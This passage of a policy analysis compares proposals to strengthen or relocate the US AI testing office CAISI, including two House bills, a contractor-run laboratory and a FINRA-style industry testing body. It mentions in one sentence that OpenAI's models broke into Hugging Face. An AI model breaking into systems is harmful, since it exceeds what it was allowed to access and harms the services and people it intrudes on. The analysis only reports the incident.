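Burns would have been no safer under this bill. The secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, much as now, and the director would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal. Congress could add such protection, but presidents have long disputed its power to restrict whom they can fire.

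Requiring a Senate vote might have done more to prevent the embarrassment over Burns in April. The White House would have had to examine his background before nominating him, so any objection would probably have come before he started. But confirmation is slow. Arvind Raman's took about seven months, and CAISI might have spent that long under an acting director.

The bill might have made more difference in June. It would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through the commerce secretary. Under the bill, Fall would have had a good claim to join the discussions of Anthropic's models, although the White House could have argued that a series of hurried phone calls was not such a process. He could at least have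 sent officials CAISI's view of the safeguards, though they would have been free to ignore it.

The bill would probably not have prevented the June pause on public reports. It would let the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate," but a director who published against the White House's wishes could expect to lose the job. The original draft, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would at least have required the director to publish standards and guidelines, but the revised text dropped that requirement.

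When a company gives the center information, the bill would also bar any level of government from using it to regulate the company's related activities. This should encourage companies to share more. The protection would not have helped Anthropic in June, because officials acted on a report from Amazon, not on anything Anthropic had told CAISI. It could also make the center less influential, since export control officials might have to disregard some of the center's best evidence.

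### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much broader bill. According to FedScoop, it would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Transformer reported that it would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary would still choose the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

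The draft would also require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on the risks of their models. Each developer would have to hire an independent auditor, licensed by CAISI, to check that it was following these rules, Cybersecurity Dive explained. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

Licensing auditors would give CAISI its first binding power, though not directly over the AI companies. This could make the office steadier than a larger budget would. If a vacancy stopped CAISI from issuing licenses, companies that couldn't hire an auditor as a result would have a strong reason to complain. At present, a company might even find it convenient for CAISI to have no full-time director.

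The audits would probably not have settled the argument over Anthropic's Fable 5, because they would check whether a company was following the transparency rules. An auditor could approve Anthropic's reports without knowing about the technique Amazon found. The move out of NIST would have mattered more in July. Raman would not have been Fall's superior, so the department would have had to look elsewhere for an acting director.

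The draft has had trouble in Congress because it would override many state AI laws for three years. Transformer wrote that most Democrats found this part too broad, which "all but killed" the draft's chances in the current Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

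The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately. One such bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on 23 July in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This is probably the bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced that week to let the government suspend dangerous AI development.

By mid-September AI regulation had stalled in Congress and no vote was expected soon, according to St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. Neither the AI Security and Innovation Act nor the broader draft appears to have become law by early December. Any bill Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Bullock had predicted that lawmakers might rush to strengthen CAISI after "some scary thing happens." OpenAI's models broke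 into Hugging Face that same month, but this does not seem to have been enough to make lawmakers act.

### Moving the agency elsewhere

The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study whether the center should move from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department instead, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with warning people about a profitable product.

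The Energy Department looks like the best fit of the three. It has experience with national security work and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, and its laboratories already help CAISI with testing. The Defense Department would have been an awkward choice in April, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was in a legal fight with Anthropic and probably would not have hired one of its researchers to run the tests.

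Moving the center out of the Commerce Department would not make its director harder to dismiss, since the energy secretary also answers to the president. The center would also lose some of its connection to NIST's work on standards, and companies might be less willing to share models with a military department. Transformer did not expect a move soon. The White House's informal supervision of the center's staff may already have given critics of the Commerce Department part of what they wanted.

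FAS has proposed leaving CAISI where it is and creating a larger laboratory to work with it. The government would fund the laboratory, but an outside organization would run it and could pay more than a federal agency. MITRE, Fall's former employer, already runs one such center for the Commerce Department, focused on cybersecurity. A small version of the AI laboratory might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, FAS pointed to a software institute with about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million.

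The head of this laboratory would work for the outside organization, so the White House could not remove that person as easily as it removed Burns. But the department would still set the laboratory's goals and could decline to renew its contract. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI.

### An industry body modeled on FINRA

On 14 July, six days before Fall resigned, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed that AI companies pay for a new testing organization. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

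In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that companies first submit their best models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

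Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others quickly supported the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful." Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that former AI czar David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which Susie Wiles was reviewing at the White House. Wiles has since left, but Jay Clayton, the AI czar since October, once chaired the SEC and presumably understands the model well.

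Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body to start work "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In mid-September, OpenAI was still working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

This proposal would have changed Burns's position more than either bill would have. If a board had hired him, the White House could not simply have asked him to resign, and experience at Anthropic would have been an ordinary qualification. The proposal would have helped Anthropic less. A 30-day review might have uncovered Amazon's technique before Fable 5's release, but government testers and UK AISI had already examined the model by then. An industry body also could not have stopped Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from imposing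 export controls.

The main objection is that the body might favor the companies that pay for it. Kahn describes such complaints about FINRA. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted," FINRA labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, thought at least 13 deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay its fines than to follow its rules.

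In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling investments paid for the ratings. Elham Tabassi was the first chief technology officer of the institute that became CAISI. She and her coauthors would let the industry pay for shared testing tools, but would use only money from outside the industry to fund decisions about what counts as safe. They would also have companies commit money and access to their models for several years at a time, so that a company could not withdraw either after a bad result, as it can with CAISI.

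Even with a well-designed body, the government would need its own experts. Some tests require classified information, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Hassabis proposed that the body work with "appropriate federal agencies" but did not mention CAISI. The body could take over much of CAISI's unclassified work and use industry money to hire the center's best staff.

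### Who would want a stronger federal tester?

Supporters of an industry body do not all have the same aim. Sacks liked the idea partly because it would keep the government from regulating frontier AI directly, and some of Trump's aides also opposed new regulation in the spring. They might see a larger CAISI with power over auditors as the start of the licensing system they wanted to avoid.

Others want a much stronger government role. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei favors a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A cabinet secretary would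 have far more authority than a CAISI director, but the president could still dismiss the secretary at any time.

Independence can also reduce a testing agency's influence, since UK AISI seems to owe some of its own to close ties with its government. If the White House could not control an American office, officials might stop asking for its advice, much as they went without CAISI's in the first hours of the dispute over Fable 5. The bill's guarantee of a place in White House discussions is a sensible response, but it would help only if the officials there wanted to listen.
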